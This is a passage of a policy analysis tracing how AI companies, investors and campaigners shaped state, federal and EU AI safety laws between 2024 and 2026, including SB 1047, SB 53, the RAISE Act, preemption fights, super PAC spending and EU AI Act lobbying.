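Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, made the fullest version of the investors' case in a letter of 2 August. The firm argued that even young start-ups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was that many had raised that much from investors, which is different from spending it on one model. Its argument about modified models was better. The draft covered altered copies of a large model however little the alteration cost, so a small company that adapted someone else's model could fall under the law. The firm also objected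 that executives would have to swear to guesses about remote dangers, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every danger they could think of.

Anthropic (2024) took a middle position. On 23 July it wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, offering to support the bill if lawmakers made a long list of changes. It wanted the state to require companies to publish a safety protocol and punish them for lying about it, but let them decide what the protocol contained. Under its proposal, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if a poor protocol had contributed to it. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own leaders had spent months writing its safety framework and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

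On 15 August Wiener dropped the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, and changed the legal standard for developers, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. Developers would have to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, instead of giving reasonable assurance that their models would not cause one.

Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Jason Kwon both responded on 21 August. In a second letter from Anthropic (2024), Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and what the company had asked for, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but he did not endorse it. In a letter to Wiener from OpenAI (2024), Kwon opposed the bill, arguing that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were national security matters for federal agencies and that states should keep to subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

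Musk broke with most of the industry. He wrote on X that it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). The bill passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9.

### The governor's reasons

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, when a smaller specialised model could be just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not its use was risky.

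Newsom's stated reasons for the veto differed from the main opponents' arguments. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill reached too many small developers, while Newsom faulted it for ignoring small models. OpenAI wanted to leave such risks to the federal government, but Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He shared the opponents' worry about curtailing innovation. Members of Congress, including the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, had also urged him to veto the bill. A veto message contains only the reasons a governor chooses to publish, so it is hard to tell whether the opponents' lobbying or Newsom's own doubts mattered more.

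### Three laws after the veto

Newsom asked a group of experts to study frontier models. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted key elements of their report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The bill was at first about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The state Senate passed it 37–0, and in July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) considered a version with duties for large developers. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, this time with the Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature.

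Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Like the earlier bill, the new law covers models based on the computing power used to train them, which had been his main objection to SB 1047. But he now had the experts' report, and SB 53 required much less of companies. Wiener ended one social media message announcing the bill's new duties with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

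Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, suggested that other states could use California's SB53 as a template. New York's legislature had already passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act. Its author in the Assembly, Alex Bores, later became a target of the AI industry's election spending. The table compares the two California bills with New York's law (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026) and Illinois's (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

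| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers using over 10^26 operations, with the strictest duties above $500 million in revenue | Large developers with over $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers |
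| Main duties | Safety protocol, ability to shut down, incident reports within 72 hours | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Similar to New York's and California's, plus audits |
| Outside audits | Required | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

Fines fell sharply between the first bill, SB 1047, and the laws that followed. The version of SB 1047 that Andreessen Horowitz criticised set fines at 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so a first fine for a model with $100 million of computing would have been $10 million. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. New York's legislature approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated this down to $1 million as a condition of signing. For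 a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue.

A draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement in September 2025. Ten months later, Illinois became the first state to require annual audits.

### Requests that reached the final text

SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for 15 days, arguing that a shorter deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident. Lawmakers kept the 72-hour deadline, and Amodei listed it among the company's remaining complaints in his August letter. A year later Wiener wrote a 15-day deadline into SB 53, which is now California law.

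The exact match doesn't prove that Wiener took the number from Anthropic, since another company or an adviser could have proposed it. SB 53 also sets a 24-hour deadline, which Anthropic had not requested, for incidents that put people in imminent danger. New York chose 72 hours rather than the deadline Anthropic preferred.

Lawmakers acted faster on the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic asked them to abolish it and let an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, raise the threshold for covered models. Wiener removed the division within about three weeks, but the agency received more power than Anthropic wanted, including the power to issue binding requirements for auditors. Andreessen Horowitz had also attacked the division, and both companies objected to the perjury penalty, so it is unclear from the letters alone which company persuaded him, if either did. Wiener also needed to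 win votes, and the Los Angeles Times noted that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass the Assembly.

The final law, SB 53, imposes less liability on companies than Anthropic had wanted. In 2024 the company called for developers to share responsibility for a catastrophe to which their poor precautions had contributed, an incentive it described as important. Amodei warned that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk only public disapproval. SB 53 has no such liability clause, though it lets the state fine a company that breaks its own published framework. Anthropic supported the law anyway, perhaps because it decided that a transparency law was better than another veto.

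### The ten-year ban

Much of the industry had meanwhile turned to Congress. In the spring of 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's tax bill. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) describes the campaign that June for the ban, which was a top priority for Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. Marc Andreessen, who heads the firm, and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, promoted it on X. Fred Humphries of Microsoft warned against having 50 conflicting approaches to AI safety. Most companies left the lobbying to trade associations, so outsiders could not easily see how hard each one pushed.

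Opponents of the ten-year ban on state AI laws included officials from all 50 states, dozens of advocacy groups and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, wanted to protect a Tennessee law against using AI to imitate musicians. Amodei argued publicly that the ban was too blunt. Because every Democrat opposed the tax bill containing the ban, Republicans could lose only three of their own senators and still pass it, and at least four had doubts about the ban.

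On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws. The vote probably exaggerates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Still, company leaders had won over White House advisers and the Republican leadership but could not keep the Senate's support. Senators had reasons to oppose the ban that were unrelated to AI campaigners, including state pride and laws their constituents wanted.

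### An order in place of a law

Trump tried again that autumn to pause state AI rules, with support from Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (S&P Global, 2025). One option was to attach the pause to the annual defence bill, but other Republicans objected to using that bill, and by early December Republican leaders were looking for a different bill (Belanger, 2025, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

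On 11 December Trump signed an executive order. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order worked indirectly. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. He also asked other agencies to look for grounds on which existing federal law might override state law. An article for the Washington Legal Foundation found that only the Justice Department met its March 2026 deadline.

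The White House also pressured states directly. In February 2026 it wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. In June, Fiefia unseated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. This suggests that opposing the White House on AI didn't turn most Republican primary voters against him, though they may have chosen him for other reasons.

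Colorado's law aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. The state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and the court then blocked enforcement. No judge had ruled on the merits when Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement in May, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuit therefore helped change the law without settling whether the federal government could override it.

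In January, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) called for a temporary override while Congress worked out a national framework. On 20 March the White House sent Congress its own framework, which called for overriding state AI laws that imposed "undue burdens". Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told Bloomberg Government that the override was the framework's only meaningfully binding part.

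### A bill that changed direction

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on how companies develop models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, Fiefia among them, warned in a letter that companies would use such a provision in court to attack state laws. In July Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI judged the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety, but harmful overall because it overrode so much state law. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he wanted Congress to fix the draft rather than abandon it.

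The two authors then split their draft into separate bills. They put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. It would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, audits or incident reports. Those are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and Trahan's office said the bill would federalise all three (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

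In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would leave stricter state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Obernolte had not agreed to the change and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She would still need help from Republicans, because the Democrats will have only 56 of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

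### How the companies moved

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 outright but has since accepted state rules that resemble one another, though it still prefers a single national rule. In an August 2025 letter, it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or the European Union's code of practice. SB 53 contains a narrower version of this idea, which lets the state accept some federal incident reporting in place of its own. When Hochul signed New York's law, OpenAI expressed support for it while continuing to ask for a federal one.

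Anthropic's position has changed less. In 2024 Amodei wrote that Congress might in theory be the best place to deal with catastrophic risks, but he doubted it would act in time. In 2026 the company argued that courts should read any federal override narrowly and resolve doubts in favour of the states.

Musk supported California's SB 1047 in 2024, and his company sued Colorado over its AI law in 2026. A person could reasonably hold both positions, because the California bill was meant to prevent catastrophes and the Colorado law dealt with discrimination. Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047 and then campaigned to stop states from enforcing any AI laws. Google belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for one national standard, though Google may not share all of the group's positions.

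### One national standard or many state laws

The best argument for a national standard is that a developer trains one model for the whole country. If New York's rules are the strictest, the company will probably follow them everywhere, and people in Ohio will live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote out. The R Street coalition raises this concern about democratic accountability. Federal agencies also know far more than a state attorney general about biological weapons or foreign hackers. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that even Fiefia accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

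The cost argument for preemption is weaker for these safety laws. New York's law and the strictest parts of California's apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so they don't cover the small businesses that supporters of preemption often mention. Those businesses may well struggle with differing state rules on chatbots or hiring. The CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131.

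The best argument for state laws is that they already exist, and pausing them without a federal replacement would leave only unenforceable promises from the largest developers while the technology was changing quickly. States can also try different rules. If California's 15-day deadline produces careful reports and New York's 72-hour deadline produces hasty ones, Congress can learn from both. In September 2026 the attorneys general of 23 states asked Congress for comprehensive federal AI rules, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), though state officials can want a strong national law and still object to losing their own laws.

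Trahan's revision would give them both, but it would not give companies the single rule they want. Suppose Congress required incident reports within 15 days and an audit every two years. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline and Illinois its annual audit, so a large developer would have to meet both as well as the federal rules. If a state set a shorter deadline but counted fewer events as incidents, it would be harder to tell whether its law protected the public more or less than the federal one. The courts would probably have to decide, unless the revision gives that job to someone else. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

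## Election spending and lobbying by AI companies

Andreessen Horowitz campaigned for a proposed ban on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it in July 2025. The next month, the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a $100 million fund to support politicians friendly to the industry and oppose others (Fortune, 2025). Supporters of stricter rules, many connected with Anthropic, responded with a fund named Public First.

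### How money reaches a super PAC

Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts of money because of the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, according to the Los Angeles Times. They may not plan their advertising with a candidate's campaign, and they must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission.

Donors can keep their names out of those reports by giving to a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that campaigns on issues and doesn't have to name its donors. Critics call money given this way "dark money." If someone gives such a group $1 million and the group passes it to a super PAC, the super PAC will report the group as the donor, and voters who want to know who paid for an advertisement can't trace the money past the group.

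Payments out of a super PAC can be hard to trace too. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on election law, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission about two of Leading the Future's super PACs. It alleged that each had sent more than 90% of its spending to a Delaware company whose address is a mail centre, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). If that is true, the public can't tell which firms made the advertisements or what they charged.

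### Two networks and Meta

Leading the Future wants a single federal framework for AI that would override stricter state rules. Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt run its strategy. The lead super PAC funds Think Big, which works on Democratic races, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It also funds the nonprofit Build American AI.

Four people provided nearly all of the lead super PAC's money. It had received $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each, Brockman and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each, and everyone else had given about $500,000 in total.

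The network copied Fairshake, a super PAC that is funded by the cryptocurrency industry and also employs Vlasto. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million to help unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of cryptocurrency. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* describes the method as supporting friends in both parties, attacking a few opponents heavily and advertising about whatever issues voters care about. One of Leading the Future's advertisements called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

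Two former members of Congress lead Public First: Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, supports three super PACs, one for each party and one for both. The network wants safety testing, transparency and stronger oversight.

Anthropic gave the nonprofit Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, for a total of $40 million. Anthropic (2026) says that the group may spend the money on public education and policy but not on influencing the election of any candidate. However, using Anthropic's money for policy work can still free up other donors' money for elections.

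Some of those other donors are anonymous. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action had moved at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. None of that money could have come from Anthropic's restricted gift, and the nonprofit had named no other donor. The article called this ironic for a group that campaigns for transparency. Other donors gave to the super PACs openly. Dario Amodei gave $1 million, and five other people at Anthropic gave about $2.2 million between them, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

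Meta set up its own groups for state elections and announced $65 million for two of them, $20 million for one in California and $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project. Both were dormant by June 2026, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Meta's groups had spent $1.9 million, all of it through two smaller groups in Texas and Illinois.

### Why the totals differ

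Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, warns in *Tech Influence Watch* against adding up contributions, funds on hand and spending, because they are the same money at different stages. Pledges are a fourth figure. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reported that official filings showed Leading the Future raising $125 million in the second half of 2025, but the lead super PAC's filing for that year, which NOTUS examined, shows $50.3 million.

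The table lists the main figures in order. It also draws on two 2026 Axios articles, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*; Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*; and *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit.

| Network | Date | Sum | What it counts | Source |
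|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | December 2025 | $50.3m | Received by the lead super PAC | NOTUS |
| Leading the Future | March 2026 | $75.5m | Received by the lead super PAC since its launch | Transformer |
| Leading the Future | April 2026 | Over $140m | Announced by the network as raised | Axios |
| Leading the Future | November 2026 | $37.3m | Reported spending for or against candidates | Citation Needed |
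| Leading the Future | November 2026 | At least $54m | Spent on the midterms | NDTV Profit |
| Public First | June 2026 | $80m | Announced by the network as raised | Axios |
| Public First | Autumn 2026 | $23.3m | Reported spending for or against candidates | Citation Needed |
| Public First | November 2026 | Over $63m | Spent on the midterms, by the group's own count | NDTV Profit |

Announced totals can include money held by nonprofits that don't report their donors, as well as promises, which donors don't always keep. Brockman, for example, backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million. The spending totals at the bottom of each group probably include issue advertising or state races, which federal reports on candidate spending leave out, but neither network has published a breakdown to confirm this.

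Larger totals in the press usually cover more groups. Tech Oversight Project's *Election 2026* (2026) counted 17 groups that had raised $237 million by mid-June. The $250 million in White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) includes cryptocurrency money, $166 million of it spent by Fairshake. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the elections, about eight times what Leading the Future spent, though his spending was not mainly about AI.

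### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million to support or oppose him, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). He was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed by then.

Think Big spent about $8.2 million against Bores. It ran advertisements attacking him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that serves the immigration authorities, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of the network's donors. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of that work. Public First's Democratic super PAC spent about $13.2 million supporting him and presented the RAISE Act as the reason to elect him. Another super PAC, Dream NYC, added at least $1.7 million. Its two largest backers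 were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee, both of whom work on safety.

On 23 June Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, by about 39% to 35%. Spending by AI groups had favoured Bores by more than two to one. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that Lasher had at least $10 million in backing from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Including that money, the two men had roughly equal outside support.

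Lasher was also the favourite from the start. He had worked for Jerry Nadler, who was giving up the seat, and for Governor Kathy Hochul, and both endorsed him. The attacks may have cost Bores votes or helped him by making him better known. Without a poll that isolates their effect, a gap of four or five points is consistent with either explanation. Lasher was no obvious gain for the industry, since he told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

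Leading the Future could influence other politicians without changing the result. A state legislator considering an AI bill could see that writing one had brought $8 million of attacks on Bores. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours tougher rules, said before the primary that members of both parties were afraid of a repeat of Fairshake's campaign. But the race also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. Brockman dropped his second gift amid what Bloomberg called massive pushback from OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesman in October that he would not give again.

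### The retreat to safe seats

By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI. Leading the Future was not short of money, with $31.5 million left at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). White describes another motive: a small sum given to a near-certain winner can earn or reward loyalty and improves the group's record of backing winners.

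In September, Leading the Future announced $2 million for Senate candidates in Republican states, including Darline Graham in South Carolina. When her seat began to look unsafe, a new affiliate called Building the Future spent $4.8 million on the race in the final weeks, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Graham lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, with two still undecided when Bloomberg reported the count, and Public First's candidates won 10 of 17. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because so many of its candidates ran for safe seats. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, who unseated a Republican. Its losing candidates included Republicans in Alabama and Florida. Democrats did well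 almost everywhere, so neither record is strong evidence of how many votes the advertising changed.

Nobody can yet measure the effect on votes in Congress, because the new members take their seats in January 2027. Supported candidates' statements suggest that election support doesn't guarantee that they will agree with their backers. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, wants federal rules to make AI development careful and transparent. Byron Donalds, elected governor of Florida after the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for him, backed state AI regulation. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, took a position closer to the network's. Even if supported members later vote with a network, it may have chosen them because they already agreed with it.

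Leading the Future also has the easier task. It needs only to help stop a bill in one chamber, whereas Public First needs a law to pass. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, hinted at this after the election when he pointed to the Senate's 60-vote hurdle. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money. That seems more likely on data centres, where voters have made their views clear, than on the wording of an audit requirement.

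### Lobbying

After an election, companies can still lobby the winners. The table shows their own reported spending on federal lobbying, in millions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year*. The 2026 figures come from a list circulated by the Tech Oversight Project, Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and Infobae. A dash means that none of these sources gives a figure.

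| Company | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | Nearly 6 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet | 16.62 | 4.1 | 5.3 | – |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 2.6 | 3 | – |
| Nvidia | 4.95 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| OpenAI | 2.99 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |
| Anthropic | – | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |

Anthropic spent only $360,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, according to Axios, but it has outspent OpenAI in every reported quarter of 2026. Meta spent more than three times as much as Anthropic over the nine months, though it also lobbies on many issues besides AI, including privacy and children's safety.

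The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million, but the figures in the table add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods. Nvidia reports under a tax-law definition of lobbying, while the other two report under the lobbying statute. This makes the companies hard to compare but doesn't clearly explain why the totals differ. The higher total may include payments that outside lobbying firms reported.

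Federal lobbying filings list the subjects a company discussed and the offices it contacted, but not what it asked for. OpenAI reported discussing safety oversight in the third quarter, but the filing doesn't show whether it wanted more or less. Trade associations file separately, and federal reports don't cover state lobbying. A chief executive who meets officials only occasionally doesn't have to register as a lobbyist. Zuckerberg, Andreessen and Nvidia's Jensen Huang also sit on a White House advisory council on AI, where they can give advice that lobbying totals don't include.

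### Whose money it is

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. It argues that such large gifts from so few donors drown out everyone else, and that winning candidates then favour the policies their donors wanted. It proposes fuller disclosure, stricter rules to keep outside groups independent of candidates, and an end to the legal doctrine that allows unlimited spending.

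The claim that the spending drowned out other views fits the choice of candidates better than the election results. Voters heard plenty of criticism of AI and often acted on it. But both large networks promote AI and depend on people who profit from it, and people who want to halt data centres, or who distrust Anthropic as much as OpenAI, had much less money behind them. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC of workers and activists, spent about $600,000 against a Republican in North Carolina whom Leading the Future had supported in her primary.

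Brendan Steinhauser of Alliance for Secure AI Action told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That isn't true of the elections, where Public First, on the other side, reported spending more than the total Bloomberg could count for Leading the Future. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. Anthropic responded to such accusations by pointing to the "vast resources" already flowing to opponents of safeguards. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave Public First $500,000, said he wanted to counteract the industry's spending. Leading the Future denies opposing all regulation and says it wants one national framework.

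OpenAI says that it is staying out of the midterms and that its president, Brockman, gives in a personal capacity. Legally, the distinction holds because he spent his own money and OpenAI's directors had no vote on it. It is harder to maintain politically, because he was supporting the national approach that OpenAI prefers, and the company's head of global policy reportedly helped conceive the group. Amodei's $1 million was also personal, but Anthropic gave $40 million in its own name, so it can't disclaim the connection in the same way. OpenAI's employees evidently did not see Brockman's politics as a private matter, and their objections came before the only known case of a donor withdrawing a large gift to either network.

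## Executives and campaigners over the EU AI Act

No one person can block a European Union law the way Governor Newsom could block California's SB 1047. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft. The elected European Parliament and the Council, in which national governments vote, each amend it and must then agree on one text in private talks with the Commission, known as trilogues. A company or nonprofit that loses in one institution can therefore try another.

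The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act regulated uses of AI. It banned a few, put strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and education, and left most others almost unregulated. Outsiders had at least five chances to influence the Act.

| Stage | Dates | Main question still open |
|---|---|---|
| Commission draft | Up to April 2021 | Which uses count as high-risk |
| Parliament and Council texts | 2021 to June 2023 | Whether general-purpose systems count as high-risk |
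| Trilogues | June to December 2023 | What duties apply to the models themselves |
| Code of practice | September 2024 to July 2025 | How developers can show that they comply |
| Amendment | November 2025 to July 2026 | When the high-risk duties begin |

Private standards bodies also write technical requirements for high-risk systems. Corporate Europe Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns against corporate lobbying, says in *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) that industry has historically dominated these bodies. The group has gathered much of the evidence about how companies influenced the Act.

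### OpenAI and the high-risk label

A chatbot can write a poem or screen job applicants, so it didn't fit easily into a law that regulated AI by how it was used. If lawmakers had classed all general-purpose systems as high-risk, OpenAI would have had to meet strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight even for uses like writing poems.

Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used Commission records to show how OpenAI tried to keep its systems from being labelled high-risk. In June 2022, three employees told Commission officials they were worried about the label. In September, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was "not a high-risk system" by itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. The company asked them to scrap an amendment covering systems whose output could pass for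 human work. It also wanted exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions.

The amendment did not appear in the text that Parliament approved in June 2023. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said that a new exemption for systems that only assist human decisions was very much what OpenAI wanted. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of similar groups.

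The paper did not settle the matter, and in March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Members of Parliament reported 67 meetings about AI that month, the most of any month that year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each had four. The proposal also met resistance in Parliament, where the conservative Axel Voss said it would label harmless activities high-risk. OpenAI got the result it wanted, but larger companies and some lawmakers had wanted it too.

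Parliament instead created separate duties for "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Their developers would have to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the separate category. Yet in May Altman had said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, a warning he soon withdrew.

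That same month, Altman had suggested to US senators that an agency should license powerful models. The two positions are compatible, since a licence for the most powerful models would not cover every use of GPT-3. But in its paper, OpenAI cited its voluntary safeguards as a reason to avoid binding duties, and Leufer objected that the company refused to let lawmakers make those safeguards a legal minimum.

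### Mistral and three governments

On 30 June 2023 more than 150 executives, including the heads of Renault and Siemens, published a letter opposing Parliament's rules for foundation models. Fortune (2023) reported that they warned companies and investors would leave Europe. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was one of the letter's initiators and was advising Mistral, a Paris start-up then a few months old.

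Small European developers then got access to their own governments that American companies could not easily match. President Emmanuel Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had suggested something one week and the state had announced a policy based on it the next. In Germany, Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that the company wanted the law to cover applications but not models, and that the German government adopted this argument.

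American companies lobbied over the details of the act. Meta sent governments a 134-page table in the format that the trilogue negotiators used, with its own wording in the column meant for the agreed text. In October Microsoft asked for rules covering only the most capable models, while Google opposed a special tier for advanced models. France, Germany and Italy reportedly resisted any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

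After 36 hours of talks in December, the institutions agreed on transparency duties for general-purpose models and heavier duties for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. They dropped most of the other binding duties that Parliament had proposed, including checks on fundamental rights. The deal was closest to what Microsoft had requested. Google failed to prevent the top tier, and the three governments failed to keep models out of the law. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable".

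In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. The companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied on the Act, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. The overlap doesn't prove that it had, because Mistral built its own models and had its own reasons to oppose the rules. But the deal weakened the argument that lighter rules would make Europe independent of American technology companies, since Mistral would train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers.

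### Writing the code of practice

The Act described developers' duties only broadly, so the Commission appointed 13 experts to write a code of practice with specific steps. A developer that signs the code can follow those steps to show that it complies with the Act. One that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

Nearly 400 organisations took part, but not on equal terms. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, found that model developers had dedicated workshops with the experts in charge. Fifteen American companies made up almost half of the reported list of these developers. The other 350 or so organisations had to submit questions in advance for crowded online meetings, where they couldn't type comments or unmute themselves. Nonprofit groups got their own workshop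 only after the third draft, and one participant said officials told them to expect only minor changes.

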